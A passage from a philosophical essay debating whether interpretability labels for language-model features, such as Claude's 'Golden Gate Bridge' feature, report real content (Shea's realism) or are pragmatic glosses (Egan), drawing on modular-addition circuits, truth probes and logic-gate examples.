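One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a small network that checks whether its inputs match. Two of its units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the inputs are equal, both units are zero, and if they differ, exactly one is positive. The translation ignores the size of the difference and keeps a single variable with two values, "same" and "different", just as Egan's adding machine treats slightly different voltages as one state. Their test is stricter than Egan's equation for the adder because it also covers what would happen if somebody interfered with the network, but it doesn't refer to anything outside the network.

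Features are the obvious candidates for vehicles, but Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that trained networks may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Egan can accept this because she leaves open what kinds of state can be vehicles, as long as they have causal powers.

The two remaining parts are the ecological component, which consists of facts about when a feature is active across a large body of text, and the gloss, which is the label. The table compares the bridge feature with Marr's theory of edge detection.

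| Egan's scheme | Edge detection | Golden Gate Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Function computed | Light intensities to changes in their slope | Text so far to scores for the next token |
| Structures and processes | The filter and the later stages that use its results | The circuit that computes the feature's value and uses it |
| Vehicle | The structure Marr named EDGE | Direction 34M/31164353 |
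| Ecological component | Zero-crossings at several scales usually coincide with physical boundaries | Strong activity usually coincides with passages about the bridge or pictures of it |
| Gloss | "edge" | "Golden Gate Bridge" |

The two columns are not equally complete, because Marr could explain how his filter arrives at a zero-crossing, whereas Templeton and colleagues gave no step-by-step account of how Claude gets from the words of a passage to the feature's value. To find a trained network whose theory proper is close to complete, we have to look at one much smaller than Claude.

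### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. The network receives a token for each number and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers analysed its weights and activations to work out the algorithm it had learned, then confirmed their finding by removing components and observing the effect.

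The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The number *a* then corresponds to the angle *w*ₖ*a*, and the network encodes this angle by its cosine and sine. It does the same for *b*. To find the angle that corresponds to the sum, it multiplies and combines these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

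$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

Moving 113 steps along the number line means going round the circle exactly *k* times, so 150 and 37 end up at the same point. The network therefore doesn't have to compute the remainder separately.

The network then has to choose an answer *c*. Leaving aside the weight that each frequency receives, the score is

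$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which the network can obtain from the values it already has by a further identity of the same kind. When *c* is 37, the difference a + b − c is 113, every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as it can be. For the wrong answer 38, the difference is 112. With frequency 1 the cosine is about 0.998, so the wrong answer scores almost as well as the right one. But with frequency 40 it is about −0.61. Adding the two gives 0.39 for 38 against 2 for 37. (I.e. one frequency would leave neighbouring answers hard to tell apart, while several together separate them clearly. The numbers 1 and 40 are only for illustration, as the trained network settled on a handful of frequencies of its own.)

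This explanation has what Egan calls mathematical content, since patterns of activity correspond to cosines and sines, but it has no content about the world. It would be the same if the input tokens stood for teeth on a gear wheel or letters in a cipher with 113 symbols. People often describe the algorithm as rotation around a circle, which helps readers, but no step of the explanation depends on anything in the network turning. The explanation also covers mistakes, because an output of 38 would be wrong by the rules of arithmetic.

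So a theory of a trained network can be complete without cognitive content. But this example is easy for Egan because the researchers wanted to know how the network adds. Addition is already a mathematical task, so there is no gap between the theory and what it explains. A theory of Claude's answers about San Francisco would start from a question about something in the world.

### The mathematics of the bridge feature

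Every feature in the dictionary has its value calculated by the same formula, with different numbers. Nobody could tell from the bridge feature's numbers alone that it has anything to do with a bridge. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about a credit-scoring network in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They follow an applicant's financial details through the network's connections and find nothing that obviously explains what its states are about.

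Suppose somebody asks Claude what colour the bridge is and it answers "orange". On the gloss view, a complete explanation would describe how the words of the question activate the bridge feature, and how this activity raises the score for "orange". It would add that the texts Claude learned from usually describe the bridge as orange because the bridge is orange. This explanation mentions the actual bridge and even accounts for why the answer is true. But it consists entirely of causes and correlations, and we don't have to add that the feature represents the bridge. Egan makes the same argument about edges in vision.

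No such explanation exists yet for Claude's answer, so this part of the case is a prediction about what a finished theory would look like. Egan thinks any successful explanation of representation will seem to leave out what people wanted to understand. Biochemistry explains life in terms of carbon-based molecules, and a reader who expected a vital force might feel that life itself was missing from the account. In her view, a gloss connects the theory with what people originally asked about.

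Cappelen and Dever draw a different conclusion from the same observation. They hold that the contents of AI systems depend on facts about a system's environment and about society, so looking for them in the computation is a mistake. If they're right, the bridge feature could really be about the bridge even though its mathematics doesn't refer to one. The lack of such a reference therefore supports the gloss view only in combination with Egan's other claims, that facts outside the network don't single out one content and that the explanation works without one.

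### What labels do in practice

The gloss view is stronger on how researchers use labels, because they use them for the purposes Egan lists. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" connects a direction in activation space with something people already know and might ask Claude about. It is also far easier to keep track of than the feature's ID, 34M/31164353.

Egan adds that content can pick out whichever part of a state's causal role interests the theorist. Calling the frog's state a "fly" representation highlights what normally causes it, while calling it a "frog food" representation highlights its effects on the frog's nutrition. Feature labels differ in the same way, since some describe inputs and others describe effects on the output.

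The most important use of a gloss is as a placeholder for a theory that does not exist yet. Research on truth in language models, whose history Williams and colleagues recount, is a good example. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann then found that classifiers of this kind had trouble generalizing. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce behaviour appropriate to the belief's content. Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded with new datasets to address the generalization problem and interventions to address whether the model uses the state.

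Nobody in this exchange had a theory of how the model processes true and false statements. The researchers used the word "truth" to decide what to test. If a direction tracks truth, it should work for statements on new subjects, and changing it should alter what the model treats as true. The experiments measured whether the directions generalized and what effects they had. Egan counts both among the facts a theory can state without content, so the results don't establish the realist's explanation that the word was useful because it was roughly correct.

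Marr could name a structure EDGE before he had described it, and a researcher who looks for a truth direction also starts with the content. A sparse autoencoder instead supplies the vehicle first, with every weight specified, and somebody labels it afterwards. Since the vehicle is already known, the label is a placeholder for the missing account of how the model computes the feature's value and what later layers do with it. When Templeton and colleagues tested and ruled out "typing errors" as a label for the code-error feature, they learned something about what activates it, but they still did not have the circuit. In the network that adds modulo 113, by contrast, the circuit is known, so no account is missing and a label there can't be a placeholder for one.

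*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers implicitly take a pragmatist stance when they ask whether an explanation helps predict a model's failures or whether a feature can steer its behaviour. This fits the idea that labels are justified partly by their usefulness. The paper also warns that undisciplined pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness, with researchers claiming success on easy tests and avoiding harder questions about generalization. Its pragmatism is broader than Egan's because it also covers circuit explanations, which on her account are simply true or false.

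### Text as the model's environment

The comparison fits less well when we ask what the features correlate with. A frog's state correlates with flies because flies move in front of its eyes, but Claude receives only text and pictures, never the bridge itself. If workers painted the bridge blue tonight, the feature would respond to every existing passage exactly as before. Strictly, then, the ecological component in the table is about writing and pictures, so perhaps the label should be "writing about the Golden Gate Bridge".

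*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a problem for applying standard theories of representation to AI. Those theories require causal and informational relations to the world, and current systems mostly have them only through things people have written or photographed, so their states might be representations of human representations. Most of the theories also require that some process selected the states for carrying information about the world. Even if training counts as selection, somebody would have to show that it selected the bridge feature for tracking the bridge rather than what people write about it.

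In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the general question of whether the internal states of a model that learned from text can represent anything beyond patterns in language. Williams (2025) applies similarity theories of content to this question in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He finds that being confined to text seems to keep language models from the kinds of task that would give their states content about the world. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers define, and does not represent the world directly. His claim is about whole models, so it doesn't rule out a single feature being about a bridge.

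Choosing between the bridge and writing about the bridge is difficult for a content realist, but the gloss view can treat it as a familiar choice between a distant cause and a nearer one. A fly causes the frog's state through an image on the retina, and the bridge affects Claude through what people have written. Egan says that scientists usually prefer the more distant cause because it helps them explain how the organism succeeds in its surroundings. Someone explaining why Claude gives tourists good advice will likewise prefer "bridge", though "writing about the bridge" is enough to explain why it predicts the next word of a guidebook so well. Egan's requirement of a causal connection allows both labels, as long as she counts connections that run through human writers.

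A variation on Egan's two-planet example involves a planet with no such bridge, where generations of authors have produced text and pictures identical to ours as one enormous work of fiction. A company there trains a model from the same random starting point and gets the same network. Its bridge feature has the same value as ours on every passage, but a researcher on that planet would label it "the imaginary bridge". Unlike Egan's two visual mechanisms, the two language models have the same correlations with their inputs and differ only in how those inputs came about. Cappelen and Dever would say this difference is enough to give the features different contents. An advocate of the gloss view will answer that it gives the researchers different things to explain.

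The question of whether a feature represents a thing or writing about that thing arises only for labels that name something outside the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Many labels name something in the input itself. The code-error feature, for example, activates on errors in the program text that Claude receives, so no human description comes between the feature and what its label names. The same would hold for a feature that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

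### Whether there is an ability to explain

Egan's scheme also needs an ability to explain, and a sceptic could say that a language model has none, because all it does is predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. (A biologist who said that the frog merely maximizes its number of descendants would be making a similar mistake.)

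Millière and Buckner also report research on subject-verb agreement, which language models can clearly do. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at agreement. Here researchers can specify the task, the states the model uses for it and what happens without them. The gloss view may not need to settle whether this ability counts as cognitive, because a gloss is called for when people describe the target in terms of meaning or knowledge, and they describe chatbots that way all the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

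A more serious problem is that most labels are not tied to any ability. Egan requires the system to use a state in a way that helps with the ability in question. The bridge feature partly meets this condition, because steering shows that it can influence what Claude says, though only at values far above normal. Automatic methods label millions of features, mostly from the passages that activate them, without first determining what the model uses each feature for. By Egan's standard, such a label describes a correlation, and it becomes a justified gloss only once someone finds out what the feature does.

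## The case that feature labels report real content

Content realists agree that correlation alone cannot justify a label, but they think a network's training and its use of a feature can make one description of that feature correct, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. If so, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be true or false of direction 34M/31164353 in much the same way as "contains iron" is true or false of a rock.

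### Why correlation alone is too cheap

The simplest realist theories are causal-informational. They hold that a state is about whatever causes it, or about whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard definition of information:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

*H(X)* measures how uncertain we are about *X*, and *H(X|Y)* measures how uncertain we remain once we know *Y*. Suppose *X* is whether there is a fire and *Y* is whether there is smoke. If there is a fire half the time, and smoke exactly when there is fire, we start with one bit of uncertainty about fire, and knowing whether there is smoke removes it. Smoke therefore carries one bit of information about fire, and a fire brigade can use it as a stand-in for fire.

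The problem is that almost everything carries information about many things. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The same is true of the bridge feature. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one passage in 100,000 is about the bridge, one in 1,000 is about San Francisco, and 95% of the passages with strong feature activity are about the bridge. Strong activity then raises the probability that a passage is about the bridge from 0.00001 to 0.95. If every passage about the bridge also counts as being about San Francisco, strong activity raises the probability that a passage is about the city from 0.001 to at least 0.95. The feature carries information about both, and about fog and suspension cables.

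Another difficulty is that a state that is about whatever causes it can never be mistaken. In the earlier example, a state caused by cats and, on a dark night, by a large rat would be about cats or rats, so it would be correct in both cases. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that it also prevents correlation alone from determining what a model's internal states represent. If the bridge feature is about whatever activates it, its faint response to other San Francisco landmarks can never be an error.

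Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and any given property. Other researchers had reported that different models organize their activations more similarly as they grow, but much of this similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance.

### Shea's account of content

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that correlation is cheap and adds further facts to narrow down the candidates. He asks very little of the correlation itself. A state *R* carries information about a condition *C* if

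$$P(C\mid R) > P(C)$$

which means that *C* is more likely when *R* occurs. The rest of the work falls to the system's history and to the way its parts operate together.

As Egan sets out Shea's definitions, an outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and surroundings, and if natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive has stabilized it. Intentional design can take the place of such a history. A component of the system represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs its task functions by running an algorithm.

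His example is a rat at location L in a maze. The rat sees food somewhere else, its brain works out a route, and it sets off in the right direction and eats. The food reinforces the whole pattern of computation and behaviour. During all this a place cell, *R*, was firing, and its firing correlates with at least three conditions:

- C1: the rat is at location L.
- C2: the rat is at a place with a little black dot on the floor.
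- C3: the rat is at a place where certain visible features stand at certain angles to one another.

Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot had no effect on whether the route led to food. It could help explain the rat's success only if we added that a rat near the dot is probably at L, and the same is true of the angles between the visible features. Only C1 is a cause of the reinforcement, so *R* represents location L. The angles may well make the cell fire, but Shea's test concerns what causes the reinforcement, not what causes the firing.

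Many internal states are further removed from any reward. Shea describes a system in which one state correlates with the colour of a surface and another with motion at a point, and the brain combines many such states into one that correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. The organism learned to reach for the object because the object was moving that way. Colour is not part of that explanation, but it helps explain how the final state comes to correlate with the object's direction. For Shea, the earlier states represent colour and local motion because those conditions together make the object's direction likely, in a way that matches how the internal states cause one another. This requirement is demanding because the contents have to fit the whole computation at once.

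### Egan's charge of hidden pragmatism

Egan argues that Shea reaches definite contents only by preferring some explanations to others. She lists three causal claims about the frog: a fly, a small dark moving thing, and a nutritious flying object each cause its state to fire. All three claims are objectively true, and in its normal surroundings the frog exploits all three correlations equally. Shea had written that an explanation in terms of little black things would be "opaque" without the extra information that such things are usually nutritious. Egan replies that opacity matters to theorists. Once they specify the task as getting nutrients, an explanation that mentions nutrients is simpler, but the distinction between mediated and unmediated "does not pick out a difference in the world".

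Shea agrees that unmediated explanations are easier to follow, but argues that this does not determine the content. Longer texts also tend to be harder to explain, but a text's length depends on its word count, not on how hard anyone finds it to explain. The frog darts out its tongue, swallows a fly and survives, but the fly's being black does not help the frog survive. Shea compares this to an object on a set of scales, whose volume may correlate with its mass, although only the mass tips the scales.

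Shea has the better argument here. Egan's three claims concern what makes the frog's state fire, while Shea's test concerns why snapping benefited frogs. A black pellet would trigger the tongue as well as a fly would, but it wouldn't feed the frog. Shea concedes that some indeterminacy remains, because the relevant cause may be either the biological category *fly* or the ecological category *flying nutritious object*. An edible flying beetle fits only the second, and causal facts may not settle which category is right.

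Shea also warns that the philosophers' frog is too simple. In real animals, an early visual signal usually serves several purposes, which would bring its content back towards *little black thing*. Karen Neander, another realist, assigns the corresponding state in toads the content *moving wormlike stimulus*, because that is what the cells respond to. Egan finds Neander's description convenient for characterizing the cells' responses but treats it as another gloss. Realists do not yet agree on how to determine content from the causal facts, though their disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter.

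### Egan's charge that content does no work

Egan's other objection would apply even if Shea's contents were perfectly definite. She thinks that the facts he cites already explain an organism's successes and failures, and that calling them content therefore adds nothing.

Shea argued that content brings together cases that would otherwise look unrelated. Yetman borrows one of Shea's examples, a squirrel that keeps reaching a bird feeder by different routes. An explanation in terms of nerve signals and muscle movements would differ for every route. If the squirrel represents the feeder, one explanation covers them all. Egan agrees that scientists need the general explanation but says they can state it without content, by citing the correlation between an internal structure and the feeder. In her view, "represents the feeder" is shorthand for that correlation.

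In his book, Shea replied that anyone who makes this objection has already conceded everything he needs. If the facts he describes are real and explain behaviour, then content exists, and the only remaining dispute is about the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is verbal. Shea later gave a more substantial reply, which is that correlations are only some of the facts in his account. They can explain how a squirrel reaches the same place by different routes, but he needs the history of stabilization to explain why reaching the feeder counts as a success and reaching some other place doesn't.

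Egan could add this history to her theory proper, since it consists of causes and effects. But then the theory proper would contain its own standard of success, and she could no longer say that a mechanism goes wrong only relative to a task people have picked out. The question would be whether a state's contribution to that success also gives the state its own accuracy condition, as Shea thinks it does.

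In another reply to critics of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea separates how we tell that a system has representations from what makes it have them. He writes that "representations are not posited, they are discovered". We can explain why a forest of dark trees contains mostly dark moths by saying that birds ate the pale ones. Natural selection is still going on, even though the explanation doesn't mention it. Similarly, a state could have content even if nobody needed to mention it. If this is right, an explanation of Claude that never uses the words "Golden Gate Bridge" would not prove that the feature has no content.

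### Gradient descent as the stabilizing process

Language models did not evolve, but Shea's account also allows learning to stabilize an outcome. Landau and Keren therefore think that the lack of an evolutionary history need not be a decisive obstacle for language models. The obvious candidate for the stabilizing process is gradient descent, the procedure that sets a network's weights. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that really comes next, its loss is

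$$L = -\ln p$$

A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. After each batch of text, training changes the weights θ by a small step η in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Patterns of computation that help to predict the next token therefore persist and grow stronger, much as food reinforces the rat's route.

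Feedback directly rewards a high score for the right token. The bridge feature comes earlier in the process, so its position is like that of the colour and motion states. To represent the bridge, it would have to correlate with passages about the bridge, and this correlation would have to explain how later states come to give the right token a high score.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why training might produce such a feature. Writers in hundreds of languages call the bridge San Francisco's most famous landmark, an Art Deco marvel or the orange bridge. These descriptions share few words, but related text often follows them because they concern the same bridge. A network that maps them all to one internal state can use what it has learned from one passage to predict another. On Shea's test, the fact that the passage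 is about the bridge would then explain the better predictions. Like the black dot, the words "San Francisco" would help only because they make it likely that the passage is about the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz add that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions. A realist can use this to choose between labels. If telling the two bridges apart lowered the loss and the network used the feature to do it, the label "famous bridge" is too broad, no matter who is interpreting the feature.

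To find out, researchers could follow the feature through training and compare two kinds of passage: those that describe the bridge without naming it, and those that contain the words "Golden Gate" but are about the park or the strait. They would also need to trace the later steps by which the feature affects the output. Templeton and colleagues studied a finished model, so their tests can't show which passages led training to form the feature. The feature also differs from the rat's case because two training processes produced it. In one, Claude learned to predict text, and in the other, the sparse autoencoder learned to copy Claude's activations. Only Claude's own training can give its states their content, so a realist needs evidence that the autoencoder's direction matches something Claude uses.

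Even with this evidence, it would be uncertain whether the feature represents the bridge or only writing about it. Gradient descent compares the model's predictions only with text, so the bridge's colour makes "orange" a good prediction only because writers usually report the colour correctly. That looks like a further correlation, and Shea's test excludes conditions that need one. The realist can answer that the bridge, unlike the black dot, is a cause, and partly explains both how a passage begins and how it continues. But the bridge's existence doesn't vary from one passage to the next. The feature is useful on some passages and not others because only some are about the bridge. "This passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge" is probably the best content Shea's account can offer for a model that only predicts text, and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair abbreviation of it.

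His clause about design might connect the feature's content to the bridge more directly. If Anthropic designed Claude to give true answers, then success depends on the bridge's real colour. But the feature's content would then rest partly on what Anthropic's staff intended. A realist could accept this, since their intentions are facts that don't depend on what an interpretability researcher wants to explain. The appeal to design would not be much help to someone who hoped to explain meaning without assuming any.

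Landau and Keren say that researchers who make claims about what large models represent still have to identify the states that carry content, explain how these states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role inside the model. They also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any specific task. Both sides need much the same research, because without the circuit, an advocate of the gloss view has no finished theory for the label to gloss, and a follower of Shea can't say which condition is the content.

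### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* offers criteria that researchers can test on a trained network. As Yetman reports them, a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

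*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns each criterion into an experiment. To test whether the activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. To test whether the model uses that information, they remove it and check whether the model gets worse at the task. To test whether the activations can misrepresent an input, they take activations from an input that has the property, insert them while the model processes an input that lacks it, and check whether the model treats the second input as if it had the property.

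The bridge feature does well on the information test, at least when it is strongly active. The evidence that Claude uses the feature is less direct, because the steering experiment amplified it. A better test would be to switch the feature off and see whether Claude gets worse at questions about the bridge. Steering comes closer to the misrepresentation test, since it made Claude mention the bridge in replies on unrelated subjects, but the researchers had set the feature far outside its normal range.

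Passing all three tests would show that the feature affects what the model does. It would not establish which label is correct, because a feature for San Francisco landmarks in general might pass the same tests. The misrepresentation test also depends on how the feature is interpreted. Inserting activations changes the model's behavior, but the change counts as a mistake only if the feature already means that the bridge is present.

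Yetman drops misrepresentation from his conditions for representation. He argues that a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself, because this also depends on how the system uses it. Someone who holds a correct map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that gets everything else wrong. Yetman instead requires that a state carries information about something, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. He also drops Harding's relativity to a single task, arguing that a map should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city.

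To show that language models meet conditions like these, Yetman argues against the main alternative, that a model looks up memorized responses. One of his examples is a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small network on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. At best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. A table of memorized sequences would have no entries for many of those positions, but a network that keeps track of the board could still find legal moves.

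Shea agrees that this is a real alternative, not just another way of talking. He gives the example of a frog whose brain has been destroyed. The frog can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body, and it may do so through a collection of direct reflexes, without representations. So the claim that a system uses representations could turn out to be false, and a realist should welcome that possibility.

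These arguments can seem to establish more about labels than they do. Yetman is explicitly neutral on whether language models represent the world or only properties of text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that scientists first posit and then discover. Egan can accept this comparison, since she also holds that the vehicles are real and have causal powers. Much of the recent case for representations in language models is a case for vehicles and for correlations that the models exploit. Content realism also requires that these facts give each vehicle its own condition for being accurate.

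### Content as a state's function in the system

Geiger, Harding and colleagues propose a possible source for such a condition. They suggest that an internal state has its content because of its causal role in the algorithm the system runs. They cite Daniel Dennett's remark that the content of a state must be "a function of its function in the system".

The main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in that both contain matching items or both contain different ones. A simple algorithm solves the task in three steps. It sets *B*₁ to 1 if the shapes are the same and 0 if they differ, sets *B*₂ in the same way for the faces, and outputs *C* = 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

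*B*₂ meets Harding's criteria for representing that the two faces have the same expression. It correlates perfectly with this condition, and the algorithm needs it to get the right answer. It can also be wrong. Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling, so *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C* are all 1. If we force *B*₂ to 0, the output wrongly becomes 0, and we can explain the error by saying that *B*₂ misrepresented the faces. When a trained network runs this algorithm, the part of the network that corresponds to *B*₂ inherits its content. Geiger and several co-authors found such a network in 2024, although they had to rotate the space of its activations to find the variables.

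The proposal assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, since *B*₂ is about faces only because its inputs are. The bridge feature's inputs are tokens, so its causal role alone could give it at most whatever content the tokens have.

The other assumption is that we know which algorithm the network runs, which Geiger and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. We would naturally call this a mistake, but a slightly more complicated algorithm that treats that pair as an exception describes the network perfectly. If the network runs that algorithm, it has made no mistake. To speak of misrepresentation, we have to prefer the simpler and less accurate description.

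This sounds like Egan's position, and Geiger and colleagues do conclude that claims about representation are deeply intertwined with explanatory aims. But a realist can point to their suggestion that some larger system may treat the odd response as an error and push the network towards the simpler algorithm. Gradient descent does this during training, because the wrong answer increases the loss. Causal roles and Shea's history together give the realist a standard of error that doesn't depend on a researcher's taste for simplicity, at least for inputs like those in training.

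To tell whether a label holds for new inputs, researchers can test whether the network generalizes to them. If a child who solved the puzzle with faces fails when arrows replace the faces, Geiger and colleagues would say that her *B*₂ represented sameness only within some narrower domain. They report that in 2025 Huang and colleagues used variables found inside language models to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Labels that support such predictions are more than summaries of passages somebody has already read.

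### Indeterminacy and the success of the mapping

Realists have also attacked Egan's reasons for denying real content. Ramsey and Orlandi both object that indeterminacy doesn't show that nothing is represented. Orlandi adds that which contents are plausible depends on how the mechanism operates and on the system and environment it operates in. In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Heemskerk reads Egan as saying that a gloss is a way of marketing research, governed only by pragmatic principles. This overstates Egan's view, because she also requires a causal connection and a use. She replies to Orlandi that several contents still meet these requirements, and that the theory proper doesn't need any of those contents.

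Orlandi also accuses Egan of begging the question by claiming that the same kind of state could have had a different content in another system. A filter in the ear and a filter in the eye may compute the same function, but the two sides disagree about whether their states are of the same kind. For Egan they are, because she individuates states by their place in a computation. Orlandi draws a comparison with an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where. The example is awkward for a realist, because people decide whether to take the barometer up a mountain or attach it to a tyre.

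The harder challenge for Egan is to explain why her mappings work. We can predict what a system will do by interpreting its states as standing for certain things, and Orlandi thinks the realist has a simple explanation for this, which is that the system really computes over states with those contents. Similarly, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out the causes of umbrella-carrying rather than the causes of uncontrollable laughter, and the realist can say that this is because the person represents the rain.

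On Egan's account, the mapping works because the vehicles have the right causal structure and correlate with the right conditions in the normal environment. Researchers took the bridge feature's label from a sample of passages, yet it also fits Greek sentences and photographs. The realist will explain this by saying that the feature represents the bridge. Egan can say that texts about one bridge have related continuations, that training favoured a shared internal state for them, and that pictures came to activate the same state. Her answer is more informative, because "it represents the bridge" doesn't explain how the feature came to respond to all these things. Shea would accept every part of her answer and say that it describes what it is for the feature to have that content.

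Egan's book gives some support to Ramsey's warning that deflationism may turn into eliminativism. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, quotes her as saying that in a naturalistic explanation "representation and content will eventually drop out of the account". Egan answers a similar charge of instability in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*. She says that scientists want their theories to hold even in environments where a particular gloss would not apply, so theory and gloss have to be separate. She also says that realism about vehicles is compatible with pragmatism about content.

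That keeps Egan from eliminativism as long as a vehicle with no content of its own still deserves the name "representation". She regards any dispute about the name as merely verbal, and Shea says the same about her refusal to call his causal facts "content". They disagree substantively about whether those facts ever favour one accuracy condition over its rivals. In the rat's case they seem to, since being at L made the route work and the black dot did not. Nobody has yet traced the training history and the circuit that would settle the question for the bridge feature.

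## The case that the features depend on our interests too

Egan and Shea disagree about content, namely whether a system's internal states have accuracy conditions of their own. But both are realists about vehicles, so they assume there is a fact about which internal states the system uses. Some philosophers doubt this assumption. They think scientists' interests also influence which patterns of activity count as vehicles, and perhaps which function a system computes. If they are right, direction 34M/31164353 may depend as much on the researchers' choices as the label "Golden Gate Bridge" does. Egan could then no longer confine the pragmatic part of a theory to the gloss, and Shea would have no definite state to assign content to.

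Egan's own account leaves room for this view. After explaining how theorists choose between "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing", she added that explanatory relevance "is, in part, a pragmatic notion". Her reader objected that what counts as the mechanism is then partly pragmatic too. We could describe the events in a frog's nervous system in purely chemical terms, so anyone who calls them a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted them.

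This objection is too weak as it stands. Our interests determine whether we study prey-catching or digestion, but cutting a certain nerve has the same effect on the tongue either way. To threaten Egan's view, a critic has to show that the vehicles or the computation still depend on our interests after everyone has agreed on what to explain.

### Looking for vehicles with a content in mind

Mace and Roskies try to show this for neuroscience. They write that vehicles "do not come pre-packaged". To find one, neuroscientists first choose something it might represent, such as the onset of a cue, a property of the stimulus or an aspect of the animal's behaviour. They look for neural signals that correlate with it, provisionally assume that these signals represent it, and propose a computation. As results come in, they revise the vehicle, the content and the computation together. The vehicle may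 change from how often a cell fires to the exact timing of its spikes, or from single cells to a whole population.

Mace and Roskies think it is disingenuous to place content outside the theory, since content guides every round of revision. They admit that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal language, but they object to basing an account of neuroscience on a theory that nobody has. They think Egan's position will collapse into either pragmatism or robust realism about both vehicles and contents.

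Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the two have confused content with the facts that help to determine it. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal bars tilted at various angles and records how a cell responds. The angle is an experimental variable, a property of the bar, and its causal relation to the cell's firing belongs to the theory proper. The dispute is over whether such variables fix a content by themselves or only together with the theorist's goals, and Egan complains that Mace and Roskies don't address this. She also denies that if a content helps someone find a vehicle, it must be essential to that vehicle.

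Egan is right that how a researcher finds a vehicle is separate from what the vehicle is. People often find something using a description that they later give up. For example, a researcher looking for a truth direction in a language model might find one that actually tracks what most people would say. Renaming it changes neither the direction nor its effects on the model.

The reply is less effective against a different worry, that two ways of dividing up the same activity might serve the same explanation equally well. The experimental variable would then leave the choice of vehicle open, and researchers might choose one for convenience. Mace and Roskies mention this kind of indeterminacy only briefly, but the philosophy of computation has a well-known example of it.

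### One gate, two functions

Shagrir describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each carrying either a high or a low voltage. The output is low only when both inputs are low. We can read high as "true" and low as "false", or the other way round.

| Left input | Right input | Output | Reading high as true | Reading low as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
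| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

Some logic gates output high when at least one input is high, and low otherwise. Such a gate computes OR if high means true and AND if low means true.

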